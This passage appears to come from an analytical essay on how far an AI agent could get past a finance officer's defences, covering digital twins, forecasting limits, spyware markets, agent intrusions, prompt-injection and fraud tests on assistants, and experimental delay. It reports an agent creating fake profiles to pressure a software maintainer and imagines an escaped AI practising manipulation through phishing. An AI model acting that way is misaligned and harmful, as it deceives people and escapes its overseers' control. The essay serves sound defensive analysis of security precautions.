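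A plan that relies on many facts goes out of date quickly. Suppose it depends on ten facts about the company, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of changing in any week. After ten weeks, the chance that all ten still hold is about 13 per cent (0.98^100). The attacker can recheck the facts before he acts, but only if he still has an open channel.

### Simulating a particular person

An attacker who could build an accurate model of the officer might test his ideas on it first and approach her only with the best one. Researchers have built such models, called digital twins, by giving a language model a large amount of information about a real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

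*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes an early study, from 2024, in which Park and colleagues built digital twins of people from interviews and surveys. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 86 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Another early project, Twin-2K-500, gave its twins more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. The twins' predictions were right 71.7 per cent of the time, or 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark.

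*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works in the 2024 study. People answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the rate at which the person's two sets of answers agree. This is a sensible yardstick, but a twin could score above 100 per cent. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a predictor that always chose her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time.

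A bigger problem is that a twin can score well without capturing much about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave people from the Twin-2K-500 sample and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes. For comparison, they tested models given less information about each person, and answers chosen at random. Accuracy here measures how close an answer was to the person's own on the scale for that question, with 1 for a perfect match. The correlation measures how well the answers track differences between people.

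| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Going from 14 facts to over 500 answers brought no significant gain in accuracy. The correlation improved to 0.197, which is still low and corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Most of the twins' accuracy came from information about how people in general answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality scores predicted from a person's writing. The models' predictions mostly stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. A model that guesses the average for everybody can have a low error without using any information about the individual.

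This is fairly good news for the finance officer, since an attacker who wants her in particular gains little from a twin that behaves like a typical accountant. It doesn't protect the public at large, because a criminal who approaches thousands of people only needs to know how people usually respond, and even the model given no information about the individuals was much better than chance at predicting this.

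The studies may also understate what an agent could learn about her. They used questionnaires to predict answers on mostly unrelated subjects. An agent with access to her mailbox would have a much easier task, because it could read hundreds of her past decisions about payments and predict the next one. Whether she phones a supplier about a new account number may depend more on company policy than on her personality.

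### Decisions that nobody has made yet

If the officer hasn't yet made a decision, no record can show what it will be, so an attacker has to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a trained team already predicts elections about as well as the data allow, because the events are partly random and some error remains however good the forecaster is. They call this "irreducible error". In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, they predict that AI will therefore not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

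Forecasters are commonly judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and still has an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, of which 0.21 is unavoidable, even though the forecast is ten points out. People can therefore score close to the limit and still leave room for improvements that would matter to someone deciding whether to risk an attack.

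In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of forecasters. The gap was closing, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. A tie would not show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because two forecasters can tie when both are near the limit of what can be predicted or when both are far from it. They would be wrong if AI beat the best human teams by a clear margin over many questions. If successive models caught up with people and then stopped improving, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

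Even if they are right about elections, the officer gets limited protection from irreducible error, because how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. Her decision about an unusual invoice may look random to an outsider but obvious to the colleague at the next desk. An attacker who reads her email gets closer to knowing what that colleague knows, and can then reduce prediction errors that he couldn't have reduced by thinking alone.

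Attackers who act only on confident predictions can also be right most of the time, even when most things are unpredictable. A forecaster in a tournament usually has to give a probability for every event, but a thief can ignore the people he finds hard to predict. In the authorship tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 was right about only 27 per cent of the texts overall, but it was right 87 per cent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 per cent or more.

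### A test with sealed predictions

Researchers could measure, without attacking anyone, how much an AI is limited by what it knows about its target. They would recruit finance officers at many companies and ask several generations of AI to make sealed predictions about each officer, such as who could release a payment in her absence next Tuesday, or whether she would telephone a supplier about a changed account number. Each AI would predict first using only public information, then with a year of the officer's email, and finally with daily updates as well. Researchers would compare the results with predictions made by her colleagues and with a simple rule based on what people in her job usually do.

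Each AI's score should count only its improvement over that simple rule, since the twin studies show how easily general knowledge can be mistaken for knowledge of a particular person. If more capable AIs with only public information scored nearly as well as those that had her email, intelligence would be making up for missing facts, and the sceptics would be wrong on this point. If every generation stayed near the simple rule until it received her email, the limit would be access to facts, as the sceptics say. If the daily updates made most of the difference, the company could protect her better by changing each week who approves which payments than by asking her to delete her old forum posts.

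## What an AI can reach, physically and through other people

Knowing who will approve payments next Tuesday helps an agent only if it can reach that person, her devices or the systems she uses. An AI running on a server starts with a network connection and perhaps some money. Sceptics argue that this gives it little access to a finance officer at her desk. Others reply that nearly everything she works with is on the same network.

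Roughly speaking, public information and accounts are the easiest kinds of access to get, devices and the organisations that have power over the person are harder, and people for hire and the room she works in are the hardest. The order is not strict, because some companies protect an email account better than their offices, and an agent can often use one kind of access to get another.

### Public information and accounts

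Anyone online can read public information. The only way to keep information back is not to publish it, and deleting a page does little once others have copied it. But reading information is not enough to release a payment.

Anyone with the right credentials can get into an account, whether or not its owner agrees. Passwords, codes sent to a separate device and staff who watch for odd logins keep most people out. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* gives some idea of how well these defences work against an AI. In 2025 hackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. They collected usernames and passwords and used them to steal private data. The AI did most of the work, but Anthropic said only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded. An agent that needs one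 particular officer's login would gain little from a few successes against other targets.

### Phones that need no mistake from their owner

An attacker usually has to get a phone's owner to do something before they can break into it. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) describes spyware that was in the store for six months, disguised as a support app for iPhone users in Italy. Apple did not detect it, but the victims still had to install it.

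Some commercial spyware removes even that step. *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes an attack on a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Around the turn of 2026, someone infected the student's iPhone with Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The student did nothing to install it and could not have seen it arrive. Pegasus lets an attacker do anything the phone's owner can, including read encrypted messages, and secretly switch on the microphone and camera.

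If the finance officer approves payments on her phone, an attacker who controls the phone may be able to approve them too.

NSO's known customers are governments. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, names Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Uzbekistan among them. It also reports that NSO has a 140-person research team with a $50 million budget, part of which goes to finding flaws in phones. In a lawsuit that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, brought against the company, an NSO executive testified that between 2018 and 2020 European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hacking phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million or $2 million.

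That comes to about $467,000 for each phone under attack at any one time, but customers could move on to new targets, so each victim cost them less. Calcalist's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* reports that customers used a single WhatsApp flaw against 1,223 targets in 51 countries, and that NSO made a $40 million profit. If those targets account for all the profit, NSO made roughly $33,000 from each. At that price, an attack would be worthwhile for a thief trying to release a $2 million payment.

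More recent prices are for the flaws themselves. The broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and up to $5 million for an Android phone, according to ForkLog. Such brokers don't tell the phone's maker about the flaws. Apple pays for reports of the same flaws so that it can fix them, and its top reward can exceed $5 million with bonuses, according to Paganini (2025) in *Apple doubles maximum bug bounty to $2M for zero-click RCEs*.

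Few criminals can afford to develop such attacks, but some now obtain ones that others developed. When Apple announced a new defence in *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, it said the only such attacks it saw came from mercenary spyware, which it associated historically with states, but criminals now use them too. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) describes Coruna, an iPhone attack kit used by a commercial surveillance operation, state-linked spies and cybercriminals. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminals accounted for most detections of government-grade iPhone spyware by November 2026.

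Most of the people Pegasus is known to have reached are of political interest. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) adds the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supported the students, and reports that attackers targeted at least 14 people in Serbia with advanced spyware in 2026. An accountant has been an unlikely victim because her invoices are of little interest to governments, but they may be very valuable to criminals.

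Each flaw also works only until the phone's maker fixes it and the owner installs the fix. Citizen Lab believes Apple fixed the flaw used on the student in a software update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* gives the update's release date as April 2025. That was months before the infection, so an up-to-date phone would probably have resisted this attack. People at risk can also turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that makes attacks much harder. The student couldn't see the spyware, but Apple sent a warning, which led to the investigation.

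The law has done less to limit NSO. A California jury ordered it to pay $168 million, but the court later cut this to $4 million, according to Meta's lawyers, Davis Polk. That is a tenth of the reported profit from the WhatsApp flaw, although the judge also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

AI could make it cheaper for both attackers and phone makers to search for such flaws. Apple says its newer defences already make working attacks slower and harder to build.

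### Organisations that have power over her

Some organisations have powers over the officer that strangers lack. Her employer can change her duties, her bank can freeze her account and the police can take her phone. Law and contracts give them these powers, and courts, procedures and identity checks are supposed to limit their use. ThePrint reports that investigators in Serbia found another spyware program, NoviSpy, on a student's phone after the student had to hand the phone over during police questioning. If somebody installed the program while the police had the phone, they didn't need a flaw worth millions of dollars, because police authority had already given them access to the device.

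An AI has no such authority, so it would have to persuade or deceive an organisation, or get inside its systems. In October 2026 it emerged that AI agents had got inside some of Anthropic's systems.

The agents belonged to Cathedral, an American security startup taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in Anthropic's systems. Its human researchers tried for a few days to break in and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on the workplace chat service Slack. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that some of these messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. The agents did not reach source code,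 customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact and account details for some customers and partners. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is usual in the industry, and that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even technically advanced organisations. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic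 could have handled its suppliers better.

The intrusion is good evidence that a wide search finds a way in, because the direct attack failed and the agents succeeded through software that Anthropic hadn't written. It is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone. Playtech.ro's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart*, a Romanian report, points out that the published accounts don't show how much of the attack needed human help. Cathedral was also invited to attack, so it had less to fear from detection than a thief would.

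Getting a company to pay also takes much more than reading its messages. But if agents had this much access to the finance officer's company, they would learn many of the private and recent facts that a public search misses.

### People for hire

With money and a believable request, an AI can get other people to act for it. Its main limits are the helpers' suspicion, their fear of the law and most helpers' lack of special access. These limits would not stop the person hired to catch a cat in Gray's reply to Cegłowski.

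There is much less public evidence of AI agents paying people for physical work than of AI agents breaking into software. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude could pay by the hour for physical help from staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, who knew they were working for an AI. They restocked the shelves, but the shop lost money, and at one point Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person. The experiment shows that an agent can buy routine labour that someone has arranged in advance, but not that it can recruit a stranger to get past somebody's defences.

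An agent can also influence people without paying them. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes a security test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person who oversaw it. That person's job, much like the finance officer's, was to stop things that should not go through. Pressure of this kind is close to persuasion, so it may fail on an officer who has made up her mind, but an agent could pressure her director instead.

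The few employees who can release the payment could lose their jobs for taking a bribe, and an agent looking for a corrupt one risks being reported. If each employee independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting an attempted bribe, an agent that approaches ten of them has an 89 per cent chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

### The room she works in

Keys, badges and colleagues who challenge strangers control who gets into an office. To act there, an AI needs a person or a robot inside, and robots are still poor at such work. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they hadn't been trained in, though they still made mistakes. Mistakes matter less in tidying, because a robot that drops a cup can pick it up again, and the household has invited it in. Getting through an unfamiliar office to one particular machine, and operating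 it before anyone objects, is much harder, and a robot can't pass for a visitor.

Physical access matters only when something can't be reached remotely. An AI without a body is at a serious disadvantage at a company that releases payments from an isolated machine. Most companies pay through networked systems, where lacking a body makes very little difference.

### An assistant that already has her permissions

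If the officer uses an AI assistant, she may give attackers a new means of access. To be useful, the assistant needs to read her email and files, and perhaps make payments. An attacker who misleads the assistant can use those permissions without stealing her password or persuading her.

The software that connects assistants to other systems is one weak point. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on a widely used standard for such connections. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in November 2026.

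Attackers can also deceive the assistant itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal-SEA*, tested seven models as personal assistants on 608 simulated tasks based on real frauds. Another AI played the attacker, talking to the assistant and sending it forged documents, pictures, websites and videos. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant paid money or leaked sensitive information. The tests had four levels, each more favourable to the attacker than the last.

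| Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacker knows little about the user, and the assistant can check claims independently | 16.3% |
| Attacker has basic information, and the assistant can still check | 18.2% |
| Attacker has details such as past transactions, and independent checks are restricted | 19.9% |
| Accomplices also back up the attacker's story | 27.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,064 runs, so either of the two smaller steps could be due to chance. The jump when accomplices join is too large to be chance, and all seven models did worse. But the attackers' scripts and forged material could also change between levels, so accomplices may not explain all of the rise.

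In a separate comparison, adding forged material to text-only attacks raised the success rate from 19.9 to 29.2 per cent, even though the assistants carried out more of the available checks. In one task, GPT-5.6-Sol paid for a family holiday after finding that a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, all supplied by the attacker, agreed with one another.

Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 7.1 per cent of tasks and against GPT-5.6-Sol in 34.5 per cent. But Opus 5's caution also led it to refuse 32.1 per cent of legitimate requests in a further test. Explicit safety rules cut GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on the Chinese tasks from 34.8 to 10.8 per cent, apparently by making it more reluctant to act, since it was no better at recognising the forgeries.

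Older models did worse in tests of OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, planted hostile instructions in material the assistant read. With no defence, it did what the attacker wanted in 34 to 67 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the attack. The better of two defences reduced this to between 10.5 and 22 per cent. The models included GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to today's assistants.

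An assistant can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) used simulated tools to examine 473 popular add-ons for OpenClaw. They searched for ordinary-looking settings and instructions that would lead an assistant to cause harm nobody had asked for, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. They found at least one case for 75.1 per cent of the add-ons. The search tried many set-ups and was designed to find harm, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of users will have problems. It suggests that an officer can't judge an assistant's safety from the add-on alone. Scheduled tasks were more likely than direct requests to lead to actions without the user's confirmation, which is a concern for any company whose assistant pays invoices on a schedule.

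None of these tests used real money or real victims, so they can't show how often an attacker would get a message to the assistant, whether its owner would notice the attack, or whether her bank would stop the payment. These obstacles could make real attacks less successful. But a real attacker might use a stronger AI and could try the same trick on many assistants.

### Which of the officer's doors close

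Two ordinary precautions block many of these routes. The bank requires a second person's approval before it releases any money, and an employee confirms a request by calling the number already on file for the person who supposedly made it.

| Door | Without either precaution | With a second approver | With a call back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her login | Open to anyone with her credentials | The attacker needs another login too | She learns of a payment she didn't approve |
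| Her phone | Open to a rich attacker | The attacker needs another device too | Works if the call goes to a different phone |
| Her director | Open if he can release the payment alone | Closed unless somebody else agrees | Exposes a request that he didn't make |
| Business software | Open as far as its permissions go | Closed for payments but not for reading | Exposes a false payment but not spying |
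| Her AI assistant | Open as far as its permissions go | Closed if the second approver checks independently | Works if a person makes the call |

She can't stop an attacker from reading public information, and strangers normally can't enter the office. By default, the easiest routes for an attacker are through a director who can act alone and through any software or assistant with permission to pay. Most attackers, though not all, would be unable to use her login or get into her phone.

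A second approver is of little use unless it is independent of the first. Suppose a company has two AI assistants approve each payment, and an attacker can fool either of them 27.4 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the attacker fools both about 7.5 per cent of the time (0.274²). If they are copies of the same model reading the same forged invoice, the figure could stay close to 27.4 per cent. A person who only glances at what an assistant has approved also adds little protection.

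A call back works because the attacker didn't choose the number. The assistant that paid for the holiday had checked the attacker's material only against other material he supplied. An attacker who can change the number on file or add himself to the list of approvers can get round both precautions, so those changes also need a second approver.

### Following an attack from the network to the payment

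Most of this evidence covers one kind of access at a time. Spyware reached phones, Cathedral's agents reached business records, and simulated attackers fooled assistants. The evidence doesn't show how often an AI that starts with a network connection could get a payment made after a particular officer had refused it.

Researchers could test what an AI can reach with the help of companies that agreed to take part. Each company would set up a harmless test payment that its finance officer had orders to refuse. An AI agent would try to get the payment released, starting with an internet connection, a fixed budget and no inside help. A referee would stop the agent before it harmed anybody outside the trial. The researchers would record the kinds of access it gained, how long each took and every step a human carried out for it. Some companies, chosen at random, would add a second approver and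 a call back to confirm the payment. Others would release payments only from an isolated machine, and the agent could try to hire people to reach it.

If agents often got into accounts and software but hardly ever released a payment at the companies with both precautions, the sceptics would be right that access is a strong limit and easy to impose. Their opponents would be more convincing if agents regularly released payments there by routes that the precautions did not cover. Success against the isolated machine would be their strongest evidence, because the agent would have had to get a person into the room.

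## Whether faster thinking can replace trial and error

An agent that has got into the company's systems still has to find out what works there, and that may take several tries. Sceptics say that any plan has some steps that depend on outside events, and that an agent can't shorten them by thinking faster. If the finance director answers his email once a day, for example, writing a better message won't get a quicker reply. Hardly anyone disputes the claim in this form. How well these delays protect the finance officer depends on how many such steps an attack needs and how long each one takes.

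### The part of a plan that waits

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share f of the total time speeds up by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose an agent's plan takes 30 days, with 20 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for people to reply. If the agent thinks a thousand times faster, the 20 days shrink to about half an hour, but the plan still takes just over 10 days. The speedup is slightly less than 3, and faster thinking alone can't raise it above 3.

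Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. But ten days of waiting gives this agent time for what used to be 27 years of thinking, and it could use some of that time to look for a plan with less waiting. Suppose the ten days consist of five email exchanges of two days each. A plan that needs only two exchanges would take just over four days, more than seven times as fast as the original.

The total time can be written as

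T = H/k + n × w

where H is the thinking time at the old speed, n is the number of trials that have to follow one another, and w is the wait for each. Kelly's point about the metabolism of cells concerns w. His critics mostly have n in mind.

### A simulation with a built-in floor

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tests the sceptical claim with a computer simulation. A searcher works through a pool of ideas, some of which it can test only after confirming others. In the harder versions, at least nine ideas in ten are useless. The searcher's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. Each test takes one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. The table gives the average time to make every useful discovery within reach.

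| Searcher | β | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost random | 0.0009 | 814 | 80,626 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

In Luuk's physical version, even the perfect chooser needs 902 units, which is about nine tests at 100 units each. Luuk concludes from this that experimental delay sets a hard limit on how fast progress can be. But that limit comes from the set-up, in which the searcher runs one test at a time, each test gives a yes or no about one idea, and the problem fixes how many ideas need confirming.

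Luuk acknowledges that the fixed test time is the model's "strongest structural commitment". A superintelligence might design tests that settle several questions at once, or find quicker substitutes. Luuk replies that any new method would itself need testing. It would, but a laboratory only has to test the method once and then saves time on every later test. The simulation leaves out this saving.

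Luuk also derives that, when nearly all the ideas are useless, one searcher can be faster than another by at most the ratio of their β values. That ratio is 9 for the superintelligent and ordinary searchers (0.9 / 0.1), but nobody has measured β for people. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 90.

The results arguably support the sceptics' opponents more than the sceptics. In the physical version, the ordinary searcher needs about 88 tests and the superintelligent one about ten. At one test a day, the ordinary searcher takes about three months and the superintelligent one about ten days, even though the individual tests are no faster.

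Luuk then added ten checkpoints where the searcher had to wait for authorisation, and found that they slowed the superintelligent searcher most. That is true proportionally, since in the digital version its time rose nearly fivefold, from 10.5 to 51.5 units, while the ordinary searcher's rose from 90.3 to 146. But the checkpoints added more time for the ordinary searcher (about 56 units against 41), and the superintelligent one still finished in about a third of the time. A compulsory wait before large payments is nevertheless worth having, because it gives the officer's colleagues time to respond.

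### Fewer trials instead of faster ones

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post answering Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a superintelligence could get more out of them by choosing the most useful ones and running them faster, on a smaller scale and many at a time. The post suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

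In some problems, intelligence can replace most of the trial and error. Someone looking for one item among a thousand may have to check 999 of them, but ten questions are enough if each rules out half of the remaining items. Ten is the fewest yes-or-no questions that guarantee an answer, so intelligence can greatly reduce the number of trials but not eliminate them. Some problems don't allow such questions. For example, a login page doesn't reveal that the first half of a password was right, so someone guessing can't work it out one part at a time.

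*Think Twice* also says that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. Examples like this show that people can overlook an idea for centuries. They are a biased sample, however, because a search for inventions that needed only an idea leaves out those that needed more.

### Succeeding at the first attempt

An attacker may get only one try at the finance officer, so it matters whether an AI could get something complicated right the first time. *Contra EY*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, addresses this question in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described an AI that designs microscopic machines and uses them to kill everyone. The post objects that he assumes the machines would work without a long series of failures first.

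The post separates projects that build on earlier work from those that start almost from nothing. Lockheed designed and built a fighter plane in 143 days during the Second World War, when engineers already had decades of experience with aircraft. The Wright brothers needed four years to build their first successful plane. By the post's count, another 23 years passed before mass production, though a commenter pointed out that 200,000 aircraft had served in the First World War, well before then. According to the post, an AI would probably need at least 30 years before it could do without people to perform physical work for it.

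Some commenters thought an AI could skip experiments by simulating the physical world. Another replied that exact simulation of complicated systems takes far too much computing power. In this commenter's example from electronics, an AI tool can do a three-hour calculation in three seconds with 94 per cent accuracy, but an engineer would still want the full three-hour calculation before paying a factory to make the product.

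A better reply was that an AI doesn't need exact predictions if it can choose designs that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5 per cent, a designer can allow 10 per cent extra. Similarly, an attacker can choose a plan that works whether the director answers on Tuesday or Thursday.

Backups help too. A plan with ten independent steps, each of which works 94 per cent of the time, succeeds at the first attempt about 54 per cent of the time. With an equally good and independent backup for each step, that rises to about 96 per cent. But a backup is only useful if nobody has reacted to the first failure.

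One commenter observed that software failures nearly always look, in hindsight, as if someone smart enough could have avoided them, yet people still can't write large programs without trial and error. A greater intelligence might foresee more of these failures, but hindsight doesn't show how many, because a failure often reveals the fact needed to predict it.

Another commenter expected an AI to improve on human research speed if people cooperated with it, but thought secrecy might be a big constraint. An attacker targeting the finance officer has this problem because, unlike a scientist who can ask a colleague why an experiment failed, the attacker can't ask the company why it blocked a payment.

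### Proofs and patients

AI has made much faster progress where a computer can check its results. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and the agents proved that they can. The proof took them about 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 agents worked on the problem.

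A month later OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 more long-standing problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. The agents seem to have failed on about nine problems in ten, but those failures used only computing power and did not make any problem harder to solve.

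Medicine makes a fair comparison, because researchers there use AI heavily but have to test the results on people. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It was the first drug to complete a mid-stage trial after AI had both found its target in the body and designed the molecule. The developers took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for testing, instead of the usual three to four years. *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (City News Service, 2026) reports that rentosertib's final-stage trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029. Each of the 320 patients will receive treatment for 52 weeks, about 500 times as long as it took to formalise and check the Navier–Stokes proof.

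Amdahl's law limits how much speeding up one stage can speed up the whole process. Suppose finding a drug candidate takes three and a half years and the trials take six, which is within the usual ranges that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives for the three phases. Cutting the first stage to 18 months makes the whole process only 1.27 times as fast. Even if AI found candidates instantly, the process would be less than 1.6 times as fast. As of October 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US regulator.

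AI could also reduce the number of trials by choosing drugs that fail less often. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 per cent of drugs from companies built around AI advance from the second phase, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. At those rates, getting one drug through that phase takes 2.2 attempts on average instead of 3.4. The data are limited, and City News Service cites a 2024 analysis that found no advantage at this stage.

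Automated laboratories make experiments quicker but don't remove the wait between them. OpenAI connected GPT-5, a much older model than today's, to a laboratory where robots run the experiments. OpenAI says the system tested more than 36,000 reactions for making proteins, in six rounds of about 6,000. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost of production by 40 per cent compared with the previous best. R&D World reports that the work took six months. The model had to see each round's results before planning the next.

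### Which of the two an attack resembles

Breaking into software is more like mathematics. An attacker can often run the same program on his own computer, where he learns at once whether an attack works and nobody else sees it fail. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that people were discovering software flaws at a sharply higher rate. The OpenSSL encryption project, for example, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026.

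METR cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose only 10 per cent. Sceptics would expect this gap if attackers need access and time as well as a flaw. But attackers sometimes use a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so attacks using the newly disclosed flaws may still follow.

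Predicting how the finance officer will react is more like medicine. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, quoted by City News Service, says that computers can model proteins well but not yet patients. He was talking about patients' bodies, but the officer's reaction to an odd request is hardly easier to model. The attacker has to wait to see how she reacts, and she may be more careful afterwards.

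In other ways a thief has an easier job than a drug company. The rentosertib trial takes years because lung function declines slowly and the researchers have to measure an average effect over hundreds of patients. The thief needs only one success, can see within days whether the money has arrived, and has no regulator to satisfy.

Fraud is an established trade, so a fraudster is closer to Lockheed's position than to the Wright brothers'. Luuk's simulation includes a similar case, where the searcher starts with most of the knowledge it needs and none of the ideas are pure noise. Superintelligence makes little difference there, because the ordinary searcher finishes in 22 units and the superintelligent one in 12. This doesn't help the target, since both finish quickly. Luuk accepts that the argument from slow experiments is weakest in purely digital settings, such as machine-speed financial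 transfers. Requiring a physical key or a second person's approval restores some of the delay.

### Practising on somebody else

Each probe may alert the officer, so an attacker can't test many plans on her. He can practise on a simulation of her instead, but if it is imperfect, some plans that work in the simulation will fail in reality. Suppose he has 1,000 plans, of which ten would succeed. In his simulation, 90 per cent of the good plans and 5 per cent of the bad ones work, which leaves him with about nine good plans and 50 bad ones. If he picks one of those at random, his chance of success rises from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, so he will still probably fail. If only 0.5 per cent of the bad plans worked in a better simulation, his chance would be about 65 per cent.

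The digital twins described earlier fall far short of that standard for a particular person. Simulated software can be much closer to the original. If the officer's company uses a common AI assistant, an attacker can practise on his own copy as often as he likes, although the company may have given its copy different permissions and instructions.

An AI can also practise on real people. One commenter on *Contra EY* imagined an escaped AI testing its skill at manipulation on strangers through phishing emails and dating apps, where failure would have almost no consequences. This seems largely right for an AI that is hard to trace, and it is a serious gap in the argument that trials on people must be few.

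Trying approaches on other people mainly teaches the AI how people in general behave. Suppose one approach works on 30 per cent of finance officers and another on 10 per cent. If the AI doesn't know which is better and picks at random, it has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving its target, a particular finance officer. After trying each approach on 50 other officers, it will almost certainly know which is better, which raises its chance to 30 per cent. Trying them on thousands more won't raise it further unless the AI also learns which kinds of officer fall for which approach, and can tell which kind the target is.

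Unlike most people he could practise on, she has also already looked at this payment and refused it, so a method that works on officers who have never heard of the supplier may fail on her. His practice can even help her if her bank serves some of the other companies, because the bank's fraud team may recognise the method by the time he uses it on her.

### When waiting helps the attacker

Delays in an attacker's plan can protect the officer. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that even a brilliant plan has to wait if it depends on things that don't exist yet, such as new radio transmitters all over the world. People can use that "vulnerability window" to frustrate the plan. The window may be short for the officer, because the banks, payment software and couriers that an attacker needs already exist.

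An agent with no deadline can wait for somebody to make a mistake. If it has access, it can watch ordinary payments go through without probing anyone. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any week that the company leaves an opening, perhaps because both the officer and her deputy are away. An agent that needs the payment by Friday has a 2 per cent chance of finding an opening, while one that can wait a year has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^52).

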